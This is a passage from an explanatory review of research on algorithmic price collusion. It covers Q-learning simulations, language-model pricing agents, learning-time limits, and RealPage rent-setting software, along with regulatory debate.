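Drivers who compare prices, however, can find a lower one only if some station offers it. In a small town where every station's software immediately matches every price cut, a driver who checks an app may see the same high price at every station. The best evidence that this happens comes from Germany, which had some of the most complete public price data anywhere and dozens of apps that showed it to drivers.

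## Whether algorithms need to see their rivals' prices

The German petrol data can't show whether pricing software needs to see rivals' prices, but researchers can test this in simulations by hiding those prices from the programs. If the programs still reach high prices, they don't need seller-side transparency to do so, even if people do.

### Programs that see only the market price

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, who ran the best-known Q-learning experiments, also tested programs that can't observe their rivals directly. Their *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021) adapts Green and Porter's market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and see the resulting price but not each other's output. The price is a number $d$ minus the two sellers' combined output, and $d$ is equally likely to be 290 (weak demand) or 310 (strong demand). Competing sellers would each produce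 100 units, for an average price of 100, while a cartel's members would each produce 75, for an average price of 150.

A program in this market can't always tell from a low price whether its rival cheated. Suppose it produces 75 units and the price is 140. Either demand was weak and the rival also produced 75, or demand was strong and the rival cheated by producing 95. Roughly a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way. The table shows the average profit gain in 1,000 runs of each version.

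| | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Programs see both sellers' output | 84% | 80% |
| Programs see only the last price | 90% | 76% |

When demand was steady, programs that saw only the price did better than those that also saw the rival's output, because the price then reveals that output and the program has to fill in a table of 555 entries instead of 3,375. With random demand they did slightly worse. Allowing for both effects, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that not seeing the rival's output lowered the profit gain by about nine points. The loss doubled to about 18 points when they let $d$ range from 250 to 350, but the profit gain was still 72%. In the original version it was 73% with three sellers and 67% with four.

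Prices were lower than the profit percentages suggest. If both sellers always produced the same amount, a profit gain of 76% would correspond to an average price of about 126, only halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

The programs remember only one round, so they can't count how long a price war has lasted. They learned to produce more the lower the last price was, but not quite enough to hold the price down. The price therefore recovers a little each round, output shrinks in response, and the price war gradually ends. If they answered every low price with high output, the price would stay low and the war would never end. Weak demand sets off the same sequence even when no program has cheated, as in Green and Porter's model.

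However, both programs observed the same market price, which falls whenever either seller produces more. A shop that doesn't know its rivals' prices can infer them only from its own sales, and chance may lower one shop's sales but not another's. Calzolari and colleagues left such shocks, and sellers with different programs, for later research.

### Hiding the state of demand

Sellers may also lack information about demand. In Wang and Ye's experiments, two Q-learning programs with no production costs sell the same product, and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Each round is equally likely to be a slump or a boom. If the lower price is $p$, buyers want $6-p$ units in a slump and $10-p$ in a boom, so the monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. The programs can't observe whether a round is a slump or a boom, but a third party can, and it commits in advance to a rule for what it will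 tell them.

It may reveal everything or nothing. Under a third rule, upper censorship, it always reports a boom truthfully but also reports some slumps as booms, so only a report of a slump is certain to be true.

In standard theory, information about demand both helps and hurts a cartel. For example, informed sellers can charge 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom, and together they earn 17 per round on average. Uninformed sellers have to charge 4 in both and earn 16. But informed sellers also know when cheating is most profitable. In a boom, a seller that undercuts gains 12.5 at once and then loses 8.5 per round in the price war that follows, so a discount factor of about 0.60 is needed to deter it. An uninformed seller expects to gain 8 at once and then lose 8 per round, so a discount factor of 0.50 is enough.

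Less patient informed sellers can still collude, but they have to make booms less tempting by charging less in them. At a discount factor of 0.55, the best they can do is to charge 1.71 in a boom and 3 in a slump. Wang and Ye's formulas give these joint profits per round:

| Discount factor | Nothing revealed | Everything revealed | Best upper censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 16.0 |
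| 0.55 | 16.0 | 11.6 | 16.5 |
| 0.60 or more | 16.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

At 0.55, under the best form of upper censorship, sellers hear "boom" in about a third of slumps. Whenever they hear it, they charge about 4.5, and their doubt about whether the boom is real keeps them from cheating.

In theory, then, impatient sellers should earn more when they know nothing about demand, and patient sellers when they know everything. Wang and Ye found the reverse when they trained 1,000 pairs of programs under each rule at each of 50 discount factors between 0.50 and 0.99. They found the same reversal with the demand formula that Calvano and colleagues used. Upper censorship beat full disclosure at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. But among patient programs it worked best when the third party disguised more slumps, whereas in theory the third party should disguise fewer as sellers become more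 patient.

Wang and Ye attribute the reversal to the way Q-learning learns, since the reversal doesn't depend on the demand formula, but they don't identify which part of that process causes it. The size of the table may contribute. With disclosure, a program also keeps track of the last two signals, which increases the number of entries it has to learn from 1,331 to 5,324, so it tries each one less often. Calzolari and colleagues suspected the same problem when the profit gain fell from 76% to 65% after they gave their programs a memory of three rounds instead of one. A larger table could explain why patient programs did better without the extra information, but not why impatient ones did better with it.

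Wang and Ye warn that stopping intermediaries from sharing data with sellers may backfire when pricing programs give heavy weight to future profits, as they would for a firm that reprices daily. The warning applies to data about demand. The two programs saw each other's last price in every version of the experiment, so it did not test the effect of hiding prices.

It also matters whether both sellers have the information. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs that saw the state of demand learned to charge less in booms, as theory predicts. When only one program saw it, the other reacted to that program's lower boom price as it would to cheating. Price wars followed, and prices ended up low in slumps as well. Giving the information to only one seller therefore did more to prevent collusion than giving it to both or neither.

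### When sellers reprice at different times

In most simulations the programs set their prices at the same time or take strict turns, but real sellers do neither. Conjeaud and colleagues let two Q-learning programs reprice at random times, and varied both the probability that they repriced together and what each program could see.

| What the program sees | Always reprice together | Reprice independently |
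|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | High prices, if the programs rarely experiment | Competitive prices |
| Rival's average price since its own last change | High prices | Barely above the level of untrained programs |
| Rival's current price | High prices | High prices |

Programs that see nothing about each other can reach high prices by accident, depending on timing. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low. While both programs charge the high price, both earn well, and their estimates of what that price earns rise. Then one tries the low price and earns more, the other does the same, and both end up earning little. Each program updates only its estimate for the price it is charging, so both programs' estimates for the low price fall below their old estimates for the high one. If this happens to both at the same time, they return to the high price together.

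When one program raises its price alone, its rival is still charging the low price, and the first program soon lowers its price again. Conjeaud and colleagues showed this by letting two programs reprice together for 100,000 rounds and then making their timing independent. The estimates for both prices fell, and the programs ended up charging the low price most of the time.

They conclude that accidental high prices of this kind are unlikely in retail, where sellers rarely reprice at the same moment, and more likely in repeated auctions, where all bidders bid at once. A law that makes all sellers reprice together, like the one in Perth or Germany's noon rule for price rises, removes this protection.

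When the programs repriced independently, they kept colluding only if they could see their rival's current price. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that online marketplaces give sellers' software only average prices over time, and that regulators limit the automatic collection of current prices from websites. Shoppers would still see every price, but a program can read whatever a shopper can, so these limits would be hard to enforce. The evidence is also fairly limited, because the versions where programs see something about their rival had ten training runs per setting.

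### Language models that can't see the rival

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They started with agents much like those of Fish and colleagues, which see a round-by-round record of both sellers' prices, and changed one feature at a time. In the usual two-seller market, the original agents charged about the monopoly price. So did agents that had to choose from a list of 21 prices, or give a probability for each price on the list.

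Changing the information the agents received had a much larger effect. Hiding the rival's price cut the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price roughly in half, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Doing both lowered prices further. When the agents also gave probabilities and revised them only every 50 rounds, prices were 13% of the way from competition to monopoly. Bichler and colleagues ran each version only five times, and results varied a lot between runs, so these effect sizes are rough.

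With full records and visible prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' notes were about the rival, for example how to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, 3% to 6% were, and most of the others were about which prices had sold well.

These agents always faced a copy of themselves, but Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that had the full record with one that had only a summary, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. No price could exceed 0.36, and competing sellers would charge about 0.13 at most. When both agents could see the rival's price, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 of 300 rounds. The agent with the summary matched its rival in two-thirds of those rounds, undercut it by one step in the rest, and took 66% of the profit.

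When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, the average price fell to 0.26, still twice the competitive level. The informed agent kept returning to a high price, so the second agent learned from its own sales that it could keep selling at high prices, and it earned 71% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the exact figures mean little. But hiding prices from one seller need not bring prices down to the competitive level if another seller keeps its price high.

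### Programs that ignore their rivals

Some programs reach high prices with no information about rivals at all. The simplest case is a seller that treats its market as if it were alone in it. Take the market that Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, use for their simulations. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ sells, on average,

$$2.5-p+0.4q$$

units. The competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. Suppose each seller looks only at its own past prices and sales. If the two sellers' prices happen to move up and down together, then $q$ always equals $p$, and each seller's sales seem to follow $2.5-0.6p$. Customers look less sensitive to price than they are, and the price that maximises profit under that formula is 2.08, the cartel's price. If the two prices move independently, each seller measures its customers'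 response correctly and the price settles at 1.56.

Prices can move together simply because sellers use the same software. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes a 2021 result by Hansen and colleagues in which identical programs with no random element try the same prices at the same time, so neither produces data on what it would gain by undercutting the other.

Wu and Zeevi tested whether such results last when demand is noisy and sellers experiment with random prices. When sellers that ignored each other experimented less and less over time, prices could end up at a wide range of levels. Of three simulations with the same settings, one ended near the competitive price, one near the cartel's price and one in between. When the sellers kept experimenting at a constant rate, prices moved to the competitive level. Sellers have a reason to keep experimenting, because one that experiments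 much more than its rivals earns more than they do.

Sellers that took their rivals' prices into account earned more than sellers that ignored them, and prices were competitive whenever at least one seller took rivals' prices into account. Ignoring rivals is therefore an unreliable way to collude, because a seller that can see its rivals' prices has a reason to use them, and using them lowers prices in this model.

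Other learning methods fit this pattern. Bichler and colleagues ran pairs of standard learning programs in the market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. When both programs used the rival's price, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000. One of these profit-only methods favors prices whose profitability is still uncertain, and when two copies of it competed, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. Seeing rivals' prices can help a program learn to undercut as well as to retaliate.

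### Punishing oneself

In Matteo Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, the programs that learned to punish themselves for price cuts saw only their own past prices. Courthoud was responding to the economist Joseph Harrington, who had suggested that in this simple setting the law could forbid programs to base prices on a rival's past prices. Programs that punish themselves would comply with that rule and still charge shoppers too much.

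A rational seller whose rival doesn't react to price cuts can keep undercutting indefinitely, so it would not punish itself like this. These programs had not learned that.

### High prices without threats

In 2025, Quanta Magazine reported on the pairing of a no-regret program with random prices. This pairing is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because with the right no-regret program neither seller gains by switching. Suppose the cheaper of two sellers gets every buyer, costs are zero and no buyer will pay more than 1. Seller A uses the no-regret program and seller B uses the random prices. B charges 1 in 37% of rounds and less in the others, choosing the probabilities so that its price is at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for any $p$ between 0.37 and 1.

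If A charges slightly less than $p$, it sells with probability $0.37/p$ and earns about

$$p\cdot\frac{0.37}{p}=0.37.$$

A earns the same whatever it charges in this range, so it gains nothing by cutting its price. A small change in B's probabilities makes a price just under 1 the best choice for A. A then sells in the 37% of rounds when B charges 1, and earns about 0.37 per round. B sells in the other 63%, at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns about 0.37 per round. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to zero.

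B could undercut A's highest price in every round, but this would work only until A's program learned to charge less. More generally, prices also end up high under other rules for B if it earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices at random. In numerical tests, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* found an average price of at least 74% of the monopoly price.

The result depends on the two sellers using different kinds of program. If both use one of the common no-regret methods, the price in this market falls to the competitive level.

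### Collusion or a failure to compete

Economists have usually defined collusion by how firms keep prices high. On Harrington's definition, which Calvano and colleagues adopted, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to price above the competitive level. Without such a scheme, a firm that prices above that level is failing to maximise its profit. If its program overcharges because it never learned to undercut rivals, the firm would want a better program, and competition might then bring prices down.

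Much of the evidence on Q-learning supports this second reading. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in all but one of their 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its behavior. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point. Those prices would have recovered from any disturbance, so their return to a high level after a forced cut doesn't show that the rival has finished punishing. They also wrote punishment rules by hand and showed that the rules fit in the same table, so the programs could have stored a real threat but didn't learn one.

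Other programs seem to learn real punishments at least some of the time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced method that can choose any price rather than pick from a list. The programs saw only market prices and their own profits. In 36% of simulations, punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the rest, the possible gain from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

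That seems far from the average gain of 17.5% that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found, but they searched for the best plan over any number of rounds. In their study too, a single-round cut to the most profitable price was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. So a program has little to gain from an occasional small experiment and perhaps much more from a plan sustained over many rounds, which it is unlikely to find by chance. Its prices may stay high for a long time even if its threats would not deter a determined rival.

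Theory doesn't settle which kind of behavior to expect. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning programs charge a high price regardless of what has happened before, which it calls "naive collusion". Under other conditions, they respond to any price cut by charging low prices forever.

High prices without threats fit neither side of Harrington's distinction, because no seller punishes another and each maximises its profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* therefore suggests widening the definition of collusion. The computer scientist Jason Hartline disagrees. "Collusion is a two-way thing," he told Quanta Magazine, and in this case one seller's random pricing is enough to keep prices high. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the paper, pointed out that choosing prices badly has never been illegal, and said that he doesn't know what regulators should do.

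*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that the harm comes from the prices themselves, whatever rule produced them. It uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, but notes that regulators need the narrower meaning. Regulators need it because the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding rivals' prices may stop a program that relies on threats from keeping prices high, but it does nothing about a program that never learned to undercut, and may remove the information that would have taught it to.

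Hartline proposes allowing only pricing programs with no swap regret, meaning that in hindsight a program could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. If all sellers use such programs, prices become competitive. Hartline and two students devised a way to check for this property without reading a program's code.

A ban on pricing programs exchanging information, even indirectly, would also rule out programs that learn to compete well. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies programs that learn only from their own payoffs. Even these programs' choices become correlated, and a program that makes full use of its own experience can profit from the correlation. In some games this continues however long they play. The games in the proof were built to show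 this, however, and the ban may not have the same effect on two sellers setting prices for one product.

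## The data and learning time that collusion takes

Seeing rivals' prices is of little use to a program that hasn't learned how to respond to them, and learning can take a long time. In simulations, Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. Some researchers think this is the main obstacle to collusion. They argue that programs may be able to collude without exchanging messages, but that real markets change too often and produce too little data for them to learn how.

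### A moving target

In 2017, Ittoo and Petit replied on technical grounds to legal scholars who expected learning programs to collude. Q-learning loses its guarantee of finding the best policy when rivals are learning too. Suppose one program finds that a price of 1.81 earns well as long as its rival charges the same. If the rival starts trying 1.66, the first program's estimate is out of date, and once it responds, the rival's estimates are out of date too. Ittoo and Petit compare this to shooting at a moving target.

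A program could try to predict its rivals by keeping a table for each of them too, and working out at every step a combination of prices at which no seller would gain by changing only its own. Ittoo and Petit object that the program would need to know what its rivals earn, which is private. The tables would also grow quickly with the number of sellers. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, each program would need about 100,000 entries in a market of two sellers and more than 10 billion in a market of four.

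When Calvano and colleagues tested ordinary Q-learning three years later, nearly all pairs of programs settled on stable strategies anyway. However, the rival's learning was the only thing that changed in the main simulations. In another version, a firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit gain fell from 85% to less than 60%, and the programs punished price cuts only mildly. With hourly price changes, 10,000 rounds is about 14 months, so many real markets probably change at least as often.

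### How the table grows

Ordinary Q-learning needs only one table per program, but that grows quickly too. With 15 prices and a memory of one round, $n$ sellers can produce $15^n$ different situations, and the program needs an entry for each of its own 15 prices in every situation. That makes

$$15^n\times 15=15^{n+1}$$

entries. The last column shows how many times the program's random experiments alone would lead to an average entry, if they faded as fast as in Calvano and colleagues' representative two-seller experiment.

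| Sellers | Entries in each program's table | Tries per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 21 |
| 3 | 50,625 | 1 |
| 4 | 759,375 | 0.05 |

Two sellers that remembered two rounds instead of one would also need 759,375 entries each. Three sellers' programs would have to experiment for about 20 times as long as two sellers' programs to try every entry as often, and four sellers' programs for more than 400 times as long. Groups of three and four programs still charged well above the competitive price, so a large table doesn't by itself make sellers compete. But it does leave programs with poor estimates for rare situations, including those that follow a price cut.

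### From rounds to years

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, two programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle. Other settings took from about 400,000 to several million rounds. How long this is in years depends on how often sellers can change their prices. Amazon's interface for sellers accepted at most 30 updates an hour, according to Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (2021). The last column below shows how much of the value of collusion remains if it begins only after 850,000 rounds, using a yearly discount factor of 0.95.

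| Price changes | Time for 850,000 rounds | Value of collusion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 2,300 years | practically none |
| Once an hour | 97 years | less than 1% |
| 30 times an hour | 3.2 years | 85% |
| Once a minute | 1.6 years | 92% |

In the German petrol data, stations changed their prices about once an hour, and Frick notes that margins took a couple of years to rise. Two years of hourly changes is about 17,500 rounds, or 2% of the rounds Q-learning needs. So the stations' software almost certainly didn't learn high prices by Q-learning from scratch. It may have used a faster method, learned from old data, or followed a rule that somebody wrote.

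The figure of 850,000 rounds somewhat overstates the delay, because prices began to rise long before a pair of programs counted as settled. Calvano and colleagues counted a pair as settled only when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds.

But the bottom row of the table is too optimistic for most sellers. A round has to last long enough for the seller to measure how a price affects sales. In the main simulations, a formula gives the exact profit at each price, so one try is enough to learn it. A shop sees only whether individual visitors buy. If 20% of visitors buy at one price and 22% at a slightly lower one, the shop needs about 6,500 visitors at each price to tell the difference reliably. With 1,000 visitors a day, testing both prices takes nearly two weeks.

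Financial markets are the most likely exception. Calvano and colleagues point out that millions of rounds could take place there within days or even hours, but their model of sellers and shoppers doesn't directly apply to trading.

### Why the programs can't simply hurry

According to den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, Q-learning is slow because of how it works, so better settings would not solve the problem. They reduced the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, so each program's table has only eight entries. Then they worked out which pairs of pricing rules are stable, meaning neither seller gains by changing its rule alone.

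In one stable pair of strategies, both sellers always charge the low price. In another, they charge the high price until one of them charges the low price, and then both charge the low price forever. In the third, both charge the high price after a round when their prices matched and the low price after a round when they differed, so a price cut leads to only one round of low prices before the high price returns.

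The two collusive rules are stable only once the programs have mostly stopped experimenting. While a rival picks most of its prices at random, its behavior barely depends on what the other seller did, so rewarding or punishing it is pointless. In the main simulations, the forgiving rule became stable after about 12,300 rounds, when each program was picking at random less than 29% of the time. Programs whose tables still favored the low price then had to try the high price in the same round by chance, often several times, before the tables changed. The chance that both would try it in a given round was about 2% at that point, and it fell below 0.01% by round 40,000 as experiments became rarer.

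The programs' experiments delay collusion but also let the programs find it. Den Boer and colleagues varied how quickly the programs reduced their experimenting, with 1,000 runs at each speed.

| Rounds until the forgiving rule is stable | Runs that ended with both programs using the same collusive rule |
|---|---|
| 123 | 1% |
| 1,231 | 16% |
| 12,309 | 46% |
| 123,086 | 54% |
| 1,230,860 | 55% |

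Even with eight entries, programs that train only briefly rarely learn to collude. If prices change hourly, the middle row means a wait of about 17 months before the forgiving rule becomes possible.

Den Boer and colleagues also argue that collusion learned this slowly is worth nothing to the firm. Calvano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per round, so profits after the first 165 rounds make up less than 0.1% of the total the program is supposed to maximise. During those 165 rounds, the programs choose nearly all their prices at random. They still earn more than competing sellers would, but only because most prices on their list are above the competitive price. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than competition does.

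This argument relies on a discount factor of 0.95 per round, which no firm would use for short rounds. A firm that repriced hourly with that factor would care almost nothing about next week's profits. A yearly factor of 0.95 is equivalent to about 0.999994 per hour, and a firm that patient would be willing to wait three years for a cartel's profits.

Den Boer and colleagues found that very patient Q-learning programs collude less. In the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in a collusive pair fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. They suggest that the program's table entries, which estimate long-run profits, become too large to learn in time. The entry for steady monopoly profits is about 7 at a discount factor of 0.95 and nearly 58,000 at 0.999994, and the program has to reach such values in small steps before its experiments fade out. This method therefore makes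 it hard to get programs that are both patient and collusive. Den Boer and colleagues still expect that specialists could build collusive software with more sophisticated methods.

### Collecting the data

Where prices are public, collecting them is routine. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. Elsewhere, a firm can run a script that visits a rival's website as a shopper would. A shop that sells 10,000 products and checks four rivals every ten minutes collects nearly 6 million prices a day. *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet* (Gautier, Ittoo and van Cleynenbreugel, 2023) points out that somebody who knows the trade then has to clean these data by hand, which is expensive. Two shops may list the same kettle under different names, for example, or include delivery in one price and not in the other.

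Many prices are not public. Suppliers to other businesses seldom post what each customer pays. An online shop that tailors its discounts to each of 100,000 customers and changes them daily may charge 100,000 prices for one product in a day, and a script posing as a shopper sees only the price it is offered. Ittoo and Petit doubt that rivals could follow each other's strategies in such a market.

Even a price that everyone can see may be hard to interpret. A rival that starts an aggressive sale may have too much stock, a cheaper supplier, or be close to bankruptcy. It may also, as Ittoo and Petit observe, be strong enough to try to bankrupt others. As in Green and Porter's market, a program has to choose between risking needless price wars and letting cheating go unpunished. Calvano and colleagues list this as an open question because they never tested a lasting change in one seller's cost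 or demand that its rival couldn't see.

Sellers may also reprice at different intervals. If one reprices hourly and the other daily, the slower program will not respond to most of the faster one's price changes. Ittoo and Petit raise the same difficulty about the length of a "round", which each firm has to decide for itself.

These gaps matter least in markets such as German petrol, where a public database lists every station's price in real time. In other markets they may be a serious obstacle. Gautier and colleagues think firms are unlikely to use complex learning programs for pricing, partly because tuning them takes a lot of work and partly because simpler statistics and human judgement are good enough for most companies. The survey of software vendors mentioned earlier suggests that some firms do use learning programs, although "learning" may only mean updating an estimate of demand.

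### Methods that learn faster

Ittoo and Petit thought that deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, might remove some of these obstacles. In a table, 1.81 and 1.85 are unrelated prices, so trying one gives no information about the other. When a neural network tries one price, it also adjusts its estimates for similar prices. Hettich found that such programs learned to collude faster than Q-learning programs, but Frick considers the improvement too small to make collusion plausible on a commercial timescale.

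Frick's own programs, described earlier, use a newer method called soft actor-critic. One network estimates how profitable each price is and another chooses the price, and the programs learn to experiment more where their estimates are less certain. They maximise average profit, so nobody has to choose a discount factor for hourly rounds. The minority that learned to punish price cuts did so within 50,000 rounds, a little under six years if prices change hourly, or five weeks if they change every minute. But the average profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that Frick gives as the benchmark for random pricing.

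Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard method, which reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 rounds. Those programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a rival could have undercut them at will. When Bichler and colleagues tested PPO, prices moved towards the competitive level, so its results seem to depend heavily on the setup.

Programs that draw more information from each round often learn to compete. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose programs calculated after every round what each of their other prices would have earned. Those programs learned faster and ended up charging competitive prices. The same happened in the market that Wu and Zeevi studied, where a seller that used its rival's price had only three numbers to learn, compared with the 3,375 entries of a Q-learning table. These results are a stronger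 argument against collusion by learning programs than slowness alone, because the information that sped up learning also showed a program how much it could gain by undercutting.

But shoppers don't necessarily get low prices while the programs learn. In Bichler and colleagues' tests, programs that learned only from their own profits typically needed 600,000 rounds to reach competitive prices, and some pairs still hadn't reached them after 10 million. At one price change an hour, 600,000 rounds would take 68 years. A petrol station whose software relies on such a method is therefore as unlikely to learn competitive pricing as it is to learn collusion.

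| Method | Tested by | Typical rounds | At hourly changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Calvano and colleagues | 850,000 | 97 years | profit gain of 70–90% |
| Learning from own profits | Bichler and colleagues | 600,000 | 68 years | mostly competitive |
| Soft actor-critic | Frick | 50,000 | 5.7 years | profit gain of about 30% |
| Learning from rivals' prices too | Bichler and colleagues | 10,000 | 14 months | competitive |
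| PPO | Frick | 5,000 | 7 months | profit gain above 80%, no punishment |
| DeepSeek language model | Keppo and colleagues | 195 | 8 days | price 22% above competitive |

The rows come from different markets and use different definitions of "settled", so only large differences between them mean much.

### Language models and the learning problem

Language models come already trained, so they can start setting prices at once. In the four-seller markets described earlier, the prices of Gemini and Claude agents mostly stopped moving after about 30 rounds, which is a month for a shop that reprices daily. Learning time is therefore only a weak limit on collusion by language models. The need for data remains, since these agents also started with a clean record of every seller's prices.

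Firms have a reason to adopt language models for pricing. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, language models earned more than ordinary learning programs because they adapted while those programs were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that also learned from the rival's price.

Cost may instead limit collusion by language models. Asking a model for a new price every round is expensive, which matters for cheap goods. Bichler and colleagues tested a cheaper arrangement, in which the model reads a summary and revises its prices only every 25 or 50 rounds, and found that it also led to more competitive prices. A firm selling low-value goods might choose this arrangement to save money, but that reason will weaken as models become cheaper to run.

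### Training before meeting the rival

Firms can also train other kinds of program before using them. Calvano and colleagues' programs completed all their rounds in a few seconds of computing time. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, played against itself for several weeks before it faced professional players.

Unlike skill at Go, a collusive arrangement may not carry over from one opponent to the next, because both programs must follow the same arrangement and different pairs settle on different ones. Suppose a program has learned with its training partner to hold a price of 1.81. If a new rival's usual price is 1.74, the program may treat it as a price cut and start a price war, even though 1.74 was also meant as a collusive price.

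Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained programs with new partners. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. Prices similarly fell when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their programs. The effect is reliable enough that *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* uses re-matched programs as examples of competitive behavior when testing a way to detect collusion.

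The new pairs learned to collude again in less than a tenth of the original time, with a somewhat lower profit gain, even though Calvano and colleagues had switched off the random experiments. A tenth of 850,000 rounds is nearly ten years if prices change hourly, but only two months if they change every minute. Advance training therefore saves a great deal of time, but it does not let programs collude from the first day.

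These new rivals were still the same kind of program, with the same settings, and had trained in the same market. A rival with a different method may exploit a trained program instead of cooperating with it. Siegieda (2026) cites den Boer and colleagues' finding that simpler programs, which learn the average payoff of each price, can exploit Q-learning. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) tries to address this weakness by giving programs multiple objectives, so that they learn to model and exploit their rivals' behavior. The paper reports that slightly more complex programs can overcome common objections to algorithmic collusion, but a program that exploits rivals well might also be bad at colluding with them.

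In the standard simulations, both firms commit to the same learning method, start it at the same time, and give it the same settings and list of prices. In the published version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026), Den Boer and colleagues think that firms could hardly match each other so closely without an explicit agreement. Another possibility is that they bought the same trained program from the same supplier.

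## Shared pricing services and the law on communication

Competitors that buy pricing software from the same supplier can avoid most of the obstacles to collusion that separate programs face. This is a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. Suppose two landlords let similar apartments on one street. If each runs its own program, each program can use only the rents the other landlord advertises, and the two have to find a common price by trial and error. If both landlords send their leases and vacancies to one supplier, its program has information that neither could get about the other, and one rule sets both rents. Nobody has to send a signal or decode a rival's strategy. The program also doesn't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because a programmer can make the landlords' joint profit its goal.

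Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, points out that a software supplier could also police the cartel by checking whether each customer charges the recommended price and cancelling the subscription of any that doesn't. But a cartel of this kind is easier to uncover because investigators can get hold of the supplier's customer list, whereas cartels normally keep their membership secret.

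### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords across the United States. According to Newsday, the recommendations come daily and landlords are free to ignore them. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) cites a report that managers accept them 80 to 90% of the time.

Calder-Wang and Kim drew on conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify the property managers that used such software. They matched the managers with yearly rents and occupancy for about 37,000 apartment buildings between 2005 and 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings and all 20 of the largest management companies used pricing software. The two leading products, similar in size, were RealPage's YieldStar and LRO, a rival that RealPage bought in December 2017.

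Such software could raise rents by coordinating landlords, or it could just help each landlord respond better to market conditions. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments than similar buildings without it, which is strong evidence for the second explanation. In the recovery they had higher rents and more empty apartments, which fits either explanation.

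Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighborhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged more and had lower occupancy. If the software only helped landlords respond faster, rents and occupancy would move in the same direction as it spread. The spread of the competing product had no significant effect. Still, unusually high running costs in some neighborhoods could produce the same pattern, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

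For their final test, they used data from ten cities to estimate how readily renters switch buildings when the rent goes up. From this they calculated how far above cost a landlord would price if it maximised only its own profit, and how far if all users of one product maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of the landlord's costs. Under the correct theory, these costs should be unrelated to things that affect markups but not costs, such as how similar the competing buildings nearby are. For the users of each product before the merger, the assumption of joint profit maximisation fitted the data significantly better than that of separate profit maximisation. There was no significant evidence that YieldStar's users coordinated with LRO's.

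Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the effect at $25 a month per apartment in 2019, a little under 2% of the average rent in the ten cities. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year, though the paper gives $1.5 billion a year. If RealPage had fully combined its two products, the effect would have been $53 a month per apartment.

The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives an estimate of $70 a month. It does not independently confirm Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, because it builds on their method and assumes that landlords using the software coordinate. Neither figure measures what RealPage's code does. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code, and they make no finding about whether anyone broke the law. They mention that a program could also overcharge because it treats each building as if it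 had no rivals, as the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's simulations did.

Pooled data might also change rents even if every landlord sets its own rent selfishly. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a way to separate this effect from collusion. They ask which rents could make sense for competing landlords, given some information the landlords might have had. Rents higher than these would require landlords to punish each other for price cuts.

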